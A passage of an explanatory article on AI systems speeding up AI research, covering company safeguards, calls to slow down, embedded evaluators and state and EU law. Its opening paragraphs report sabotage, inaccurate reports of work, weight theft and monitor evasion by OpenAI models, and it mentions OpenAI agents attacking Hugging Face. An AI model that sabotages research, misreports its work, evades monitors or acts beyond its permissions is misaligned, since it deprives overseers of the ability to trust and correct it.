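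The card describes two main ways such a model could cause harm. It could corrupt the research, for example by altering test results, producing unsuitable training data or misleading researchers about an experiment. This might look like ordinary work and do no immediate damage, but it could weaken the safety measures on later models. The model could also obtain passwords or model weights and use them to run without permission. OpenAI responded by expanding its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthening the containment around internal training and testing.

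Some other results make these safeguards less reassuring. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading a monitor that reads its chain of thought. It also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. Both new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, which is a mild form of the misleading account that OpenAI worries about. thezvi thinks monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage if they have access to both the model's reasoning and its actions, but doesn't expect OpenAI's measures to be enough when it matters most.

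OpenAI's threshold worked in the sense that the company tested for the ability, found it, said so publicly and added safeguards. But it released the model, which its policy allows if the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI itself decides whether they are.

### Calls to slow down

In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models, so that safety work could catch up. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), his reasons included the risks of misuse, serious economic disruption and losing control of AI. He expected progress to seem fast even after a slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and President Trump disagreed.

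None of this support includes a promise to slow down by a specific amount. Anthropic has committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but not to slowing down alone. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company takes the position in its prospectus that the rest has to happen across the industry. Thezvi also writes that its core business plan is "closing the loop", which he interprets as recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

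Anthropic's position is understandable, because a company that slowed down alone might let a less careful rival take the lead. But under that position, development won't slow unless competitors agree on what to limit and can check that the others comply. They would need a measure of progress that outsiders can verify, and METR's difficulties at Anthropic show that such a measure is still far off.

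Anthropic's financial commitments add to the pressure by giving it a strong reason to keep releasing better models. Observer reports that the company has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, though it has been growing very quickly. The share offering could raise tens of billions of dollars towards these costs. Under the proposed structure, Anthropic's seven founders would together control 50.1% of votes on most shareholder matters, so other investors couldn't easily outvote the founders if they decided to slow down.

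OpenAI's position has a similar tension. In September, it said that it didn't know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, and that further development should depend on people keeping control. It had also paused some reinforcement learning after its agents attacked Hugging Face, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports. Yet it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI denied signalling that it intended to pursue full recursive self-improvement.

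Four days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI could greatly speed up the development of new models as early as 2027, and that people's ability to understand and monitor them might not keep up. He called on AI companies to agree on a joint limit to development, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) ("OpenAI publishes internal model figure of 0.732, chief scientist warns AI could speed up its own development as early as 2027"). A shared limit would address companies' fear of losing to rivals if every leading company joined.

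### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluation has progressed further than any other part of Amodei's proposal. OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would start work at the company. They are to examine how well OpenAI's models are aligned and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. The arrangements include a secure place to work on site, conversations with employees, a way to settle disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication.

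The publication rules may matter most, because if a company can redact as much as Anthropic did from METR's report, its evaluators can still warn the company but can't tell the public much. KSL reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, said METR's study was separate from the company's own embedded evaluators and showed why such evaluators are a good idea.

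OpenAI also wants the law to require AI companies to disclose their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and it has begun publishing its own figures. Help Net Security reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents did 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human work, and that the median researcher using coding agents used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. High-level planning by agents remained rare. These figures would be more useful if every company had to publish them in the same form, because outsiders could then see whether one company was advancing faster than the rest or removing people from the process more quickly.

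### What the law requires

California has the most relevant law in the United States. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set capability thresholds and how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those internal risks.

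The California law therefore covers unreleased models, where AI does most of its work on AI. It also gives companies' voluntary thresholds some legal force, because a large developer that ignored its own published framework could face a fine. But the law doesn't set a limit on acceleration, and a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

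The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Its introductory text mentions models that train other models as a possible source of these risks. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* counts the Act among the official documents that raise automated AI research as a concern. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. The requirements might therefore not apply to a model that a company never sold and used only to build its successor.

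In the US, the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to KSL. In September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can enforce it in court.

None of these measures limits the use of AI to do AI research or requires companies to publish how much AI is speeding up that research.

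### Should the law restrict using AI to improve AI?

Dean Ball thinks such a ban would be a mistake, though he supports many other rules. In Hyperdimensional, he argues that the largest companies should have to host outside evaluators, disclose worrying incidents even when they cause no harm, maintain strong cybersecurity and undergo audits of their safety practices. He also wants laws around the world to keep people in control of AI development "in actual fact". He objects to treating all use of AI in AI research as equivalent to handing over that control.

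Ball argues that Anthropic's acceleration is weak recursion, in which people use a technology to improve that same technology, as they once did with iron and railways. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that people still do most of the specifying.

He also argues that the same abilities bring risks and benefits. A system that can design dangerous chemicals can also design better materials, and one that finds weaknesses in software may find them before an attacker does. Safety work also depends on capable AI, which companies use to monitor their agents, strengthen their security and study how models work. This is his most convincing argument against a ban, because thousands of agents would be much harder to supervise without AI.

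The argument from history is weaker because iron and railways improved over decades or longer, which gave governments time to respond. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-driven acceleration at the nonprofit Forethought Research, told Transformer that it is "most important to go slowly and cautiously" during the period when the most extreme risks emerge. The article cites an estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, that automation could make progress 2 to 20 times faster. At the upper end, five years of progress would take three months, whoever was formally in charge.

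METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report applies here too. If acceleration can be dangerous before AI does all the research, then keeping people in control doesn't remove the danger. Ball accepts much of this. He thinks even weak recursion could bring faster progress over the next year than anyone has seen, and could make the best systems considerably more dangerous. He proposes closer oversight rather than a limit on speed.

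Human control may also be hard to protect in law, because companies could lose it gradually. In August 2026, Claude already led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI R&D, under human supervision. If that share kept rising, employees might keep approving the work while understanding less and less of it. A law requiring control "in actual fact" would need a way to detect this. It could, for example, require companies to record how much of the AI's work a person had examined, and to show that staff can stop a training run and return to an earlier model.

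Amodei's proposal also differs from the ban that Ball opposes. It would limit how quickly models become more capable, and a company could respect that limit while using AI for most of its research, including safety research. Ball's defence of AI as a research tool is therefore not an objection to the proposal, but his concerns about economic growth and competition with other countries still count against it. If only some developers slowed down, they would lose their lead without making the others any safer.
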